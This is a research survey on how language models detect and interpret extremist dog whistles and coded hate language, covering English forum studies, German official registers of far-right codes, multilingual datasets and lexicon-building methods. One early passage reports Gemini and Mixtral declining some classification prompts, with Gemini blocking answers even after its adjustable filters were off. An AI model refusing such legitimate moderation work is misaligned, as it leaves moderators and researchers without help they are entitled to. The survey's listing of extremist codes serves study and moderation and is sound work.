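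Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the 16,550 examples by hand and found that 85.3% were right, well below the precision on the 13 test terms. At that rate, about 2,400 of the full set are wrong. Some of the errors were dog whistles with a different meaning from the one in the glossary. "Terrorists", for example, sometimes meant liberals instead of Muslims. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, a congresswoman warned that Muslims feared America's campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 detected the association between terrorism and Muslims but missed that she wasn't endorsing it.

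Gemini and Mixtral did worse at this sorting task, partly because they declined to answer some prompts. Gemini's interface blocked some answers even after the researchers had switched off its adjustable safety filters. Safeguards meant to stop a model from producing hate speech can also stop it from helping moderators find hate speech.

### The vocabulary of two extremist forums

Members of extremist forums mostly talk to one another, so their slang doesn't have to sound respectable, as politicians' dog whistles do. De Kock and colleagues collected all 19.4 million posts publicly available on Stormfront and Incels up to November 2024. To find each forum's cryptolect, or coded in-group language, they used a statistical method that places users and words on a shared map according to who uses which words. The method divides the users into clusters and selects the words closest to the clusters'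 centres, which gave 3,050 candidate words per forum.

For each forum, one expert, a doctoral researcher in sociology, then judged every candidate word using ten sample posts. The experts accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. In a pilot with 50 words each, they agreed well with one of the study's authors (Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.79). The lists are in English because the experts had instructions to reject text in other languages. The method also excluded non-alphabetic characters, so emojis and number codes such as 88 could not become candidates.

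De Kock and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mixtral families. Llama 3.3 did best on both forums at judging whether a word belonged to the forum's vocabulary, with an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. It scored about ten points lower on each forum when given a short definition of in-group language instead of the experts' full instructions.

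Llama 3.3 scores higher on misogynist vocabulary than on white-supremacist vocabulary, but the two test sets are not equally hard. Experts accepted 46% of the Incels candidates and only 13% of the Stormfront ones, so a model that answered "yes" to every word would get an F1 of 63.0% on Incels and 23.1% on Stormfront. Relative to that baseline, Llama 3.3 does better on Stormfront.

Incels also coin words in a more regular way. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) cites an earlier study's description of their vocabulary as a "combinatorial toolkit". The ending "-cel", from "incel", produces "tallcel" for a tall incel, and the "-maxx" in "looksmaxx" also appears in "healthmaxx", to improve one's health. Of the 1,401 accepted words, 570 contain one of seven such parts. A model trained on text containing "incel" and "looksmaxx" can recognise an unfamiliar compound as incel talk.

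Without those 570 words, the best F1 on Incels fell from 80.0% to 71.0%. The drop probably overstates how much the recurring parts help, because removing 570 accepted words and none of the rejected ones makes the remaining test harder for any model. The F1 for answering "yes" every time also falls, from 63.0% to 50.2%.

Recognising a word's parts did not help much with its meaning. Llama 3.3 defined words with common parts about as well as other words, and it sometimes interpreted "-cel" as related to excelling. A model may well have the same trouble with Hindu nationalists' "jihad" compounds, identifying a new one as hostile to Muslims but guessing wrongly what Muslims are being accused of.

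De Kock and colleagues also asked the models to pick in-group words out of whole posts. They expected this to be harder, but the scores were similar, possibly because they checked only one chosen word per post. Models were not penalized for also flagging ordinary words, so the scores are of little use for estimating how many false alarms a moderator would get.

### What sample posts add

For definitions, de Kock and colleagues used only Llama 3.3. It wrote 2,400 of them, 300 for each combination of forum and prompt type, and the experts marked them. Correct definitions for Incels rose from 44.7% to 90.3% with a longer prompt that named the forum, described its ideology and included ten sample posts. The sample posts explain only part of that rise, but adding them substantially improved on a prompt with the background alone.

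Sample posts help when the way people use a word shows what it means. "Roping", for example, is Incels slang for suicide, which a reader can work out from a few posts about despair. Stormfront users rely more on abbreviations and symbols, where the share of correct definitions reached only 73.5% with ten posts, hardly more than with one. Llama 3.3 expanded "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". That fits the sentence just as well, so ten more posts ending in "KLASP" would not have corrected the error.

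Sample posts can also be misleading. "Apache" is a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten sample posts containing it were about real helicopters. Whoever chooses the samples needs some idea of which uses are coded, and if a code appeared only last week, there may be just one post to show.

In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen3-4B to help compile a list of everyday English words that have acquired hateful senses. The model had to judge from dictionary definitions, with the word itself hidden, whether each word had both an offensive and an inoffensive sense. It kept 2,427 of 2,503 words when the prompt included two solved examples and illustrative quotations, but only 522 when it had the definitions alone. Franzese and colleagues attribute the difference to the quotations, which they say pulled the model towards whichever sense they illustrated.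 It is hard to say how many of the 2,427 words the model was wrong to keep, because every word on the list had one sense that a dictionary marked as derogatory or offensive and another that was neutral.

### Training on the forums themselves

Training a model on posts is a more thorough remedy than adding them to a prompt. De Kock and colleagues did this with XLM-T, a multilingual model for social media text that is much smaller than Llama 3.3. They trained it further by making it predict hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then used 2,650 labelled examples in English and as many in French to train it to grade, on separate scales, how urgently a post needs intervention and how radical it is. These examples are mostly jihadist or alt-right. Their labels cover open as well as coded extremism, so the scores don't measure how well the model decodes coded language.

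In English, the extra training raised macro-F1 in 23 of 24 comparisons. De Kock and colleagues tested three mixes of forum posts in four training set-ups on both scales. The largest gain was 5.2 points, to 62.1%, for grading how radical a post is. It came from training on Incels posts, although the labelled examples mostly concern other ideologies.

In French, macro-F1 rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and none of the gains was statistically significant. In the simplest set-up for grading how radical a post is, macro-F1 fell from 61.7% to between 57.8% and 60.0%, depending on the forum. De Kock and colleagues had expected little effect because the forum posts are mainly in English. Even so, the result suggests that training a multilingual model on English extremist posts does not necessarily improve its performance in other languages. Posts from a French forum might have helped, but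 the experiment did not include any.

### Models from 2026

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than GPT-3 and Llama 3.3. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 2,000 recent English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The posts contain coded language of every kind, including disguised spelling and euphemisms that users adopt to get past filters, so the results support few conclusions about extremist dog whistles in particular.

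With four solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored a macro-F1 of 77.1% at judging whether a post contained coded language, DeepSeek V4 79.0% and Sonnet 4.6 81.6%. The models had more trouble finding the coded expressions themselves. GPT-5.4 found 48.3% of them, DeepSeek V4 53.4% and Sonnet 4.6 61.8%. Some scores from 2024 were higher, but this isn't evidence that models have got worse, because the posts are different. Many of the TikTok captions also date from spring 2026, so some of the codes may be newer than the models' training data.

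*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) gives a better idea of where the errors come from, although it covers English-language cybercrime communities, not extremists. Models often misread coded expressions that also made sense literally. One took a coded reference to child sexual abuse material for a remark about a pizza video. Local abbreviations also caused errors. A model read "djs", short for the Australian department store David Jones, as something to do with discounts. Llama 3.3 had failed in the same two ways on the extremist forums, with "apache" and with "KLASP". Disguised spelling, with digits in place of letters, was less of a problem when the surrounding text gave enough context.

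## Which lexicons and test sets exist outside English?

Researchers need two resources to measure how well a model handles coded language: a lexicon that explains the terms and a test set that shows them in both coded and innocent use. English has both. Each row of the test set *Silent Signals Detection*, for example, gives a term, its hidden meaning, the ideology behind it, a sentence containing the term, and a label for how the sentence uses it. Other languages more often have one resource without the other.

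### Official registers

German authorities explain far-right symbols to the public in brochures and posters. *Kennzeichen des Rechtsextremismus* (2026), a poster from the Ministry of the Interior and Sport of the state of Saxony-Anhalt, gives the meanings of about twenty number and letter codes and four emojis. Besides 18, 88 and 444, it lists 124, for "Ausländerbefreites Deutschland" ("Germany freed of foreigners"), and 1683, the year the Ottoman siege of Vienna ended.

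The poster lists dog whistles and disguised spellings together. HTLR supposedly stands for "Heimat, Treue, Loyalität und Respekt" ("homeland, fidelity, loyalty and respect"), but insiders recognise the consonants of "Hitler". HKNKRZ is *Hakenkreuz* ("swastika") without its vowels and has no such cover story. A single score for the whole list would therefore mix the ability to recognise dog whistles with the ability to decode disguised spellings.

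The poster also has no sample posts. A model could learn from it what 1683 can mean, but not how to tell a far-right post from one about history. The ministry does note that signs from Norse mythology are also popular in apolitical subcultures such as the metal scene. Vielfalt-Mediathek (2020), a German online library of educational material on extremism, similarly warns that a driver with 88 on the number plate doesn't necessarily mean "Heil Hitler".

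*Rechtsextremismus*, a longer brochure from Germany's domestic intelligence service (Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, 2022), is free to download. It covers 54 banned organisations and summarises court rulings on ambiguous signs. In 1998, for example, a Bavarian court ruled that the "life rune", a character the Nazis had used, was not a punishable symbol on its own, with no reference to a Nazi organisation. The court noted that the rune also appears on gravestones and marks the aerial socket on radios. In 2008, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that publicly displaying the stylised Celtic cross, the emblem of a banned neo-Nazi group, is generally punishable unless the context is clearly harmless.

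These rulings are the closest thing in the brochure to paired examples of extremist and innocent use, but they apply a legal test. Under section 86a of the German criminal code, a court asks whether an impartial observer would take a sign for the mark of a banned organisation. A dog whistle is meant to escape that observer's notice. The provision can also miss openly extremist slogans. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that it did not cover "Ruhm und Ehre der Waffen-SS" ("Glory and honour to the Waffen-SS"), because no Nazi organisation had used those words and they were not similar enough to any real Nazi slogan. Researchers therefore can't use "punishable" and "not punishable" as labels for coded and innocent use.

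Codes are also a small part of most official publications. They take up two pages of *Kennzeichen und Symbole der Rechtsextremisten* (2024), a brochure from Hesse's domestic intelligence service, the Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Hessen. The section on symbolic language and codes takes up about six of the 221 pages of *Rechtsextremismus in Österreich 2024*, a report submitted to the Austrian parliament.

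The youth-protection body klicksafe has a leaflet for parents about emojis with hidden meanings, and it wrote its teaching material for schools with jugendschutz.net, a German centre for protecting minors online. The leaflet helps parents who see an odd emoji on a child's phone, but neither resource is designed for testing software.

These registers are all public, so they may be in models' training data. A model that correctly explains 444 may be repeating a brochure. A test built from register entries would then mostly measure memorization, and would reveal little about how well the model interprets codes that no authority has explained yet.

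### Lexicons of conflict and organised hate

Some lexicons cover the language of a particular conflict. PeaceTech Lab, a non-profit organisation in Washington, has published lexicons of inflammatory terms for countries such as South Sudan. These lexicons aim to identify words that may contribute to violence, whether coded or openly insulting, so a lexicon's size is a poor guide to how many coded terms it contains.

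The same is true of *Decoding Hate* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, the think tank behind India Hate Lab. The center describes it as a database of coded terms, slurs, slogans, conspiracy theories and harmful narratives. The press reports and studies it cites deal mostly with hostility towards Muslims in India, including the "love jihad" conspiracy theory.

Several of the cited reports describe a dog whistle used during violence in the Indian city of Nagpur in March 2025, when Hindu nationalist accounts posted pictures of cauliflowers. The pictures alluded to the 1989 mass killings in Bhagalpur, where killers buried Muslim victims in a field and planted cauliflowers over the bodies. Someone who doesn't know about the massacre sees only a vegetable, and a text filter would find no suspicious words.

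*Decoding Hate* is free to read, but the Center for the Study of Organized Hate reserves all rights, so developers may need permission to build a test set from it. It also has more than twenty pages on how to report posts to platforms such as X, WhatsApp and TikTok.

Tattle, an Indian technology group, has released a reusable list of slurs in Indian languages. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere*, researchers, activists and feminist organisations spent two years adding notes on the meaning, usage and severity of slurs contributed by the public. Tattle's browser plug-in, Uli, uses the list to blur offensive words. The notes make the list much more informative than the words alone, but it focuses on slurs and gender-based abuse and covers extremist codes at most incidentally.

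### General toxic-word lists

TextDetox provides lists of toxic words in English, Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish, German, Amharic, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. For a 2024 research competition on rewriting toxic messages in neutral language, the organisers combined existing lists for individual languages, their own lists for Amharic and Arabic, and words from Toxicity-200, a multilingual collection from Facebook's researchers.

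Even with coverage as broad as nine languages, such lists are of little use for studying codes. Compilers include a word because it is offensive, while a dog whistle works because most people find it harmless. Adding dog whistles to the lists wouldn't solve the problem, because a word list doesn't show how people use a word in context. The Hindi word *meetha*, for instance, means "sweet" but can also be an insult for a gay man, though this is ordinary abuse with no particular link to extremists. A filter that blocks every use of *meetha* will hide dessert recipes, but allowing every use will let the insult through.

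Toxic-word lists are more helpful with disguised spelling, because a program that restores altered slurs to their normal form needs to have those slurs to match against.

### Labelled posts

*Uncovering Political Hate Speech During Indian Election Campaign* (Jafri, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) presents 11,457 Hindi tweets about state elections, posted between November 2021 and March 2022 and labelled as hateful or not. These tweets may well include dog whistles, but the labels cover hate speech as a whole, so a model could miss every dog whistle and still score well by detecting open abuse. AfriHate, a collection of labelled posts in African languages, has the same problem.

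Some datasets have finer labels, such as one described in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), which separates direct from indirect hate in English, French and Arabic tweets. This is only a small step towards measuring coded language, because hate can be indirect in many ways. The paper groups dog whistles with sarcasm and stereotypes as forms of implicit hate. A sarcastic remark about a minority may be obvious to every reader, so a model could score well on indirect hate without detecting any codes.

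The Russian word list from the social network VK is a partial exception to the focus on open abuse because it includes *chekh*, which can mean either a Czech or a Chechen. But the list has no paired examples showing the word in each sense.

### Multilingual HateCheck

A classifier that has merely learned to react to certain words can still score well on ordinary datasets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) is designed to expose this weakness with short sentences that native speakers wrote to test for specific kinds of error. It adapts an English test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, and has 36,582 test cases, about 70% of them hateful. The writers could change the English examples to suit each culture, and the Hindi version, for instance, covers hatred of lower-caste people.

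The harmless cases are written to resemble the hateful ones. A template such as "I hate [group]" yields a hateful sentence for each of several groups. A contrasting sentence may negate that statement, quote it to condemn it, or direct the hatred at an object. A classifier that flags every sentence containing "hate" and the name of a minority will do well on the hateful cases but badly on the contrasting ones.

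Röttger and colleagues tested XLM-T, the small multilingual model that de Kock and colleagues later used, after training it on hate speech datasets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The classifier's macro-F1 was 84.7% on the Spanish dataset's own test posts but only 69.5% on the Spanish part of Multilingual HateCheck.

The Hindi results show why the contrasting cases matter. The classifier was trained without Hindi hate speech data. It correctly labelled 85.0% of implicitly derogatory statements, but only 40.0% of positive statements about protected groups and 10.0% of sentences that negated a hateful statement. Much of its apparent success with implicit hate probably came from a tendency to label Hindi sentences as hateful, including harmless ones.

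This problem doesn't show up in the F1 for hateful cases, because 70% of the cases are hateful and a program that flags everything would score about 82%. The trained classifier scored between 76.1% and 83.5%, depending on the language. Current language models may do much better than this 2022 classifier, but a new test of dog whistles would still need the same kind of contrasting examples.

None of the 34 types of test in Multilingual HateCheck covers dog whistles. The closest are implicit derogation and several kinds of disguised spelling, including sound-alike characters in Mandarin and Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. In Mandarin, the classifier flagged 89.3% of hateful sentences with sound-alike characters but only 52.1% of implicitly derogatory ones. It may have flagged the sentences with sound-alike characters without decoding those characters, since the rest of a sentence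 can be recognizably hateful.

Dog whistles would also be difficult to add to Multilingual HateCheck in its present form. Its cases average only 8.5 words, and Röttger and colleagues wanted each one to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. The Austrian dumpling post, for example, wouldn't meet that standard.

The English original tested slur homonyms, words that are slurs in one sense and harmless in another. This test came closer to disambiguation than anything in the multilingual version. Röttger and colleagues left it out because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents. Separate examples for each language might have solved this, but they would have made the results harder to compare.

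### Whose posts are in the datasets?

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed hate speech datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They found 143 candidates, of which 75 were documented, obtainable and focused on hate speech. English accounted for 29 of the 75, Arabic for 12, and no other language for more than seven. They could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they found.

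A survey of hate speech datasets in eight languages found that English accounted for all those available in 2016, but 39% by 2023. The survey covered hate speech in general, so the growth in other languages doesn't necessarily mean more data on dog whistles. It also left out Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

A large dataset in the right language may still come from the wrong country. Tonneau and colleagues used location data to estimate where Twitter users in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets lived. They found that Jordan was heavily overrepresented in the Arabic datasets relative to its share of Arabic speakers, as were Chile and Spain in the Spanish datasets and the United States and the United Kingdom in the English ones. The estimates are rough, especially for English, where they could locate the users behind only 8% of all posts in the datasets.

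This bias could be a particular problem for local codes. An Arabic dataset with many Jordanian authors may contain few codes from Iraq or Morocco. The same expression can also mean different things in different countries. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation for "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in the UK. A label that is correct for an English post from one country could therefore be wrong for the same post from the other.

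### What is missing

The table compares the main kinds of resource. "Innocent uses" includes both labelled examples and written warnings that a term may be harmless.

| Language | Resource | Size or scope | Coded terms? | Innocent uses? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Ministerium für Inneres und Sport des Landes Sachsen-Anhalt, poster (2026) | About 20 codes and four emojis | Yes | Brief warnings about some symbols | Free to read |
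| German | Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, brochure (2022) | 54 banned groups, symbols and court rulings | Some | Yes, in court rulings | Free download |
| Indian terms, explained in English | Center for the Study of Organized Hate, *Decoding Hate* (2026) | Nearly 90 pages | Yes, alongside slurs and conspiracy theories | Ordinary meanings of some terms, such as "halal" | Free to read, rights reserved |
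| Indian languages | Tattle's slur list, described by the Mozilla Foundation | Slurs contributed by the public | Mainly slurs | Notes on usage | Open |
| Nine languages | TextDetox (2024) | One word list per language | Not its purpose | No | Open |
| Ten languages | Röttger and colleagues, Multilingual HateCheck (2022) | 36,582 test cases | No, but includes disguised spelling | Yes, but not of coded terms | Open |

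None of these resources combines explanations of coded terms with posts that researchers have labelled as coded or innocent. For German, researchers could start with the registers, search for posts containing codes such as 124 or 1683, and ask people who know the far-right scene to label them. Kruk and colleagues built their English dataset in a similar way.

Russian, Hindi and Arabic are less well covered. The available resources mostly list offensive words or label hate speech in general, and *Decoding Hate* helps with Hindi only where its Indian terms happen to be Hindi. Platforms or local monitoring groups may well have better lexicons that are unpublished or little known abroad. But with only the resources in the table, a developer could not calculate a model's precision or recall on dog whistles in any of the three languages.

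The German registers also cover only right-wing extremism, so they would be little help with jihadist codes in German or Arabic. Left-wing codes appear mainly where the far right has borrowed them. The Saxony-Anhalt poster, for example, includes 1312, a number code for the slogan "All cops are bastards", because right-wing extremists now use it too.

Another gap is the lack of dates. A brochure from September 2022 cannot reflect how notorious *Remigration* became in Germany after January 2024, and the Saxony-Anhalt poster doesn't record when each code came into use. If a model fails to explain a code, a tester needs these dates to tell whether the model failed to learn it or the code didn't yet exist when the developer collected the training data.

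## How is a lexicon or test set of coded terms built?

The German registers can supply a list of codes but don't show how often people use a term innocently or when its coded use began. To find that out, researchers choose a community and a period, gather candidate terms, and ask insiders or specialists which ones are coded. For each accepted term, they record the meaning, the target and dated examples. They then collect posts that use the term in its coded sense and others that use it in its ordinary sense, and measure how far annotators agree on them. They withhold some of the posts from developers and update the collection as the vocabulary changes.

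### Choosing posts and judging candidates

A test set can change considerably depending on the period its posts come from. In *Antisemitic Messages?*, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023) labelled English tweets for both open and coded antisemitism. In their samples of tweets containing the word "Jews", 19.6% were antisemitic in May to August 2021 but only 5.6% in the following four months. A test set from either period alone would misrepresent how common antisemitism is, and therefore how precise a model would be in practice.

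Candidate terms can come from registers, from people who know the scene, or from statistics on who uses which words, as in de Kock and colleagues' study of two English forums. Someone then has to judge the candidates. De Kock and colleagues mostly relied on one expert per forum, while several annotators curated the lexicon of English and German antisemitic expressions in De Smedt's *Online anti-Semitism across platforms* (2021). That lexicon has over 2,000 entries and mixes coded language with dehumanising adjectives and verbs that incite violence. Researchers can calculate a separate score for the coded terms only if each entry is labelled by type.

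### Automatic discovery

Reading posts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for candidate terms. In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) assumed that people who use one code will invent others and use them in similar contexts. They searched lightly moderated platforms for posts containing any of 16 known English expressions, or seed terms, such as "New World Order", the name of a conspiracy theory about a secret world government. From these posts they extracted two- and three-word phrases that were frequent and distinctive. After removing phrases that contained openly Jewish words, they had 94 candidates.

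They then used a version of the language model BERT, which they had trained further on 56,000 similar posts, to convert the text around each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar contexts. They compared every candidate with 14 of the seed terms, leaving out two that had yielded too few posts. They repeated this comparison ten times, using a different amount of surrounding text each time. A phrase counted as antisemitic if it was closer to the seed terms than the median candidate in nine of the ten comparisons.

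The researchers themselves labeled 29 of the 94 phrases antisemitic. The program found these with a precision of 63% and a recall of 83%, for an F1 of 72%. Accepting all 94 would have given an F1 of 47%. The program wrongly flagged "end game", a harmless phrase that occurred in a post about concentration camps and the New World Order. The recall is less impressive than it looks, because it doesn't count coded terms that the first step failed to put on the list of candidates.

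Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, set a harder test, also in English. A program receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the other four fifths. The researchers used three collections:

- about 16,000 Reddit posts from Kruk and colleagues' dataset, in each of which GPT-4 had identified a dog whistle
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right
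- seven million tweets, of which six million contained no known dog whistle

They scored the programs with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, because human reviewers have to read every false suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The best of the earlier methods was Word2Vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words around it and suggests the words whose vectors are closest to those of the seed terms. Sasse and colleagues' method, EarShot, compares whole posts. It converts every post into a vector and, for each post that contains a seed term, finds the post with the nearest vector. In one version, a language model lists the dog whistles it finds in these nearest posts. In the other, a classifier or language model first discards the posts that seem harmless, then a keyword program picks out the important words from the rest.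 The table shows the better version's results for each collection, in per cent.

| Collection | Word2Vec, F0.5 | EarShot, F0.5 | EarShot, precision | EarShot, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

EarShot gained 17 points on Reddit, where every post was supposed to contain a dog whistle, but only two to four points on the more realistic collections. (Sasse and colleagues write that the earlier methods stayed below 5% everywhere, but their table shows 5.9% for Reddit.) On Twitter, EarShot found 1.5% of the missing terms. The version in which a language model lists the dog whistles found 60.3% of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions was a known dog whistle.

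Some of the suggestions scored as wrong may have been real dog whistles, because only terms in the reference list count as correct. A program therefore loses points for finding a code nobody has recorded, even though that is the purpose of discovery. Sasse and colleagues also used small models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may well do much better, though they are also more likely to have seen the English glossary during training.

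EarShot missed emojis such as the glass of milk and ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve". It also had trouble with recent terms like "jogger", which racists began to use for Black people in 2020 after the shooting of the runner Ahmaud Arbery. On Gab it mostly returned open slurs, probably because its classifier kept only visibly hateful posts and so discarded many dog whistles.

### Where these methods depend on English

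Both methods need seed terms. Sasse and colleagues could draw on a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, and a German team could begin with the official registers. For Hindi or Arabic, somebody would first have to compile a list by hand.

The programs also have to divide text into words. Kikkisetti and colleagues considered only phrases of two or three words because they couldn't filter single words effectively. German and Swedish compounds are written as one word, so the same rule would exclude *Eiernockerl*, *Remigration* and *kulturberikare*. Chinese is written without spaces between words. A program that segments Chinese text relies largely on known words, so it may break up an unfamiliar sound-alike spelling before the search for codes begins.

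EarShot uses a small English model to produce its vectors and English hate speech classifiers as its filters. Multilingual replacements exist, but a team would have to check that they handle extremist slang in the target language.

Finally, building a test set requires public material to search. Gab and Reddit have large amounts of written English, whereas the Hindu nationalist speeches that India Hate Lab documented took place in person. Kikkisetti and colleagues also relied on public sources for their labels. If a phrase was missing from the glossaries, they searched for it on Google, once alone and once with the word "antisemitism", and read the first page of results. In a language where nobody has written about a code, the same search would find nothing, and the code would go into the test set as harmless.

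### A German annotation guide

In *Codes, Patterns and Shapes of Contemporary Online Antisemitism and Conspiracy Narratives*, Steffen, Mihaljević and colleagues labelled 3,663 German Telegram messages posted from March 2020 to December 2021. They wanted to include codes they didn't already know, so they selected channels instead of searching for particular words. They started with 215 channels, kept 133 that contained many conspiracy theories or antisemitic narratives, and drew messages from those at random.

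Annotators using the Digitaler Hass project's *Annotation scheme and guide* decide whether a message expresses antisemitism and, separately, whether it expresses a conspiracy theory. They then give each antisemitic message a label for its form.

| Form | Definition | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Holocaust | Exploits the victims of the Holocaust for a political cause | Masks are the new yellow star for the unvaccinated |
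| Encoded | Expresses antisemitism without having to mention Jews or Israel | George Soros pays a petition website to manipulate opinion |
| Other | Any other antisemitic content, including open hatred | Vaccines are poison from Jewish companies |

Annotators also record whether the author supports the antisemitic idea, criticises it, or takes a neutral or unclear position. Without this label, flagging people who object to antisemitism could count as a correct detection.

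To tell encoded from explicit antisemitism, an annotator first checks whether the message mentions Jews or Israel. If it doesn't, a suspicious name alone isn't enough for it to count as encoded. For example, the guide lists Bill Gates among the names that can serve as codes. But one of its example messages insinuates that money from Gates's foundation led the magazine *Der Spiegel* to support compulsory vaccination, and the guide labels it as a conspiracy theory, not as antisemitic. The line between encoded and explicit isn't perfectly clear, since the guide treats "Zionists" as a code although the word comes close to naming Jews. The encoded category is also wider than dog whistles, because it includes comparisons with rats or tumours, which anyone can recognise as hostile.

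The first version of the guide also had a category called "structural antisemitism", for simplistic attacks on capitalism that blame a financial elite. Annotators found it hard to distinguish from encoded antisemitism, and the team dropped it. The team also removed the label "no antisemitism", because annotators were uncomfortable certifying that a message was free of it. Without that label, the data is harder to use as a test set for coded terms, which needs examples that annotators have positively judged to be innocent. An unlabeled message may be innocent, or it may contain a code that nobody was sure about.

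In Steffen and colleagues' study, two annotators each labelled 445 messages to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for antisemitism and 0.70 for conspiracy theories. These are good values, but the annotators had already discussed difficult cases in a workshop, and the study gives no separate figure for encoded antisemitism. Agreement can be much lower on finer distinctions. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, had an expert and a non-expert label German posts from Facebook and Telegram. Kappa was 0.715 for whether a post was antisemitic, but exceeded 0.4 for only 16 of 26 specific categories, partly because some categories had very few examples.

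Some disagreements in the workshop came from background knowledge. One message called pandemic measures "fascist". Several annotators took this as a comparison with the Nazis that played down the Holocaust, because Germans often use *Faschismus* to mean Nazism. Others thought the word was too general for that conclusion. Annotators also knew the messages came from channels selected for conspiracy theories, which influenced how some of them read the messages.

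The guide tells annotators not to rely on background information about people, organisations or platforms. Jikeli and colleagues instead had annotators view tweets on Twitter itself, with images, links and replies. Without context, the Austrian dumpling post would probably get no label. But if annotators use context that the model never receives, its score will drop because it lacks that context. A sensible compromise is to give annotators and the model the same context, such as the date and the post that the author was replying to.

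Teams also have to decide what to do with disputed examples. Jikeli and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.66 before discussion, resolved almost all their disagreements, and left out the tweets on which they still disagreed. Leaving those tweets out makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier, because they are the most ambiguous. A team can instead keep such posts and report the scores for them separately.

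### What shortcuts do to the scores

**Translating an English list** is the quickest way to get a lexicon in another language. Wiedemann and Wehrend write that English datasets don't transfer to German antisemitism detection "without substantial loss", but they didn't measure the loss. Translation can introduce errors because a coded term may lose its coded meaning. For example, "inner city", an American dog whistle about Black neighbourhoods, becomes *Innenstadt*, which in German just means the town centre. If the test set still labels it as coded, a model that correctly treats it as harmless will have lower recall than one that wrongly applies the American meaning. A translated list also lacks local codes such as 444, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can detect them.

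**Sampling by keyword** guarantees plenty of hateful posts, but the choice of keywords affects which kind. In Jikeli and colleagues' English data, 11% of tweets containing "Jews" were antisemitic, compared with 88% of those containing a slur that merges "Zionist" and "Nazi". A program that flagged every tweet containing that slur would have 88% precision on this sample, even if it ignored the rest of the text. Only 34% of tweets containing an older slur for Jews were antisemitic, and many of the others criticised its use.

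*How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) combined about 3,200 German Telegram messages from selected channels with about 400 tweets found by keyword. Of the Telegram messages, 14% contained antisemitic content, compared with 56% of the tweets, but most of those tweets criticised antisemitism. Encoded forms made up 49% of the antisemitic content on Telegram and 23% on Twitter. Sampling can't explain the whole gap because the platforms themselves differ, but a developer who used only the tweets would have had fewer codes to test.

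Keyword sampling also tends to inflate recall, because it leaves out posts whose codes aren't on the list. Suppose a platform has 100 coded posts and a keyword search finds 60 of them. If a model catches 48 of those 60 but only four of the other 40, its measured recall is 80%, but its real recall is 52%. Wiedemann and Wehrend, for example, searched for German words for Jews, Israel and Zionism. They had to remove posts about the footballer Jude Bellingham, since *Jude* is German for "Jew", but their search would have missed an antisemitic post that used only the juice box emoji.

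**When a model labels the examples**, its mistakes become part of the answer key. In Kruk and colleagues' English dataset, for example, roughly 15% of GPT-4's labels were wrong. A model that classified every example correctly would be marked wrong on those, while GPT-4 would get full marks for repeating its own labels. Kruk and colleagues also kept only examples that GPT-4 labeled consistently, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

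Wiedemann and Wehrend used models more cautiously. Four different models took turns suggesting labels, which the researchers used to choose about half of the 803 posts in their validation set so that rare categories would appear. They sampled the rest at random. A human expert decided every final label, so the models' errors didn't carry over. But codes that the models missed could enter the set only through the random half, so measured recall may still be somewhat too high.

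A model can also generate the examples, but it can only use codes it has already learned, so the test would leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### One entry from start to finish

The code in this example is invented. Suppose a researcher reading public far-right Telegram channels in German from the first half of 2026 notices that replies to news about asylum seekers often mention *Zugvögel* ("migratory birds"). Two specialists on the German far right read 40 of these replies and agree that the regular posters use the word to mean refugees. She writes the following lexicon entry.

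| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term and forms | *Zugvögel*, singular *Zugvogel* |
| Ordinary meaning | Migratory birds |
| Coded meaning | Refugees, who should go back |
| Target | Asylum seekers in Germany |
| Community | Public far-right Telegram channels |
| First and latest known use | 3 February 2026, 28 June 2026 |
| Evidence | 40 archived replies, judged by two specialists |

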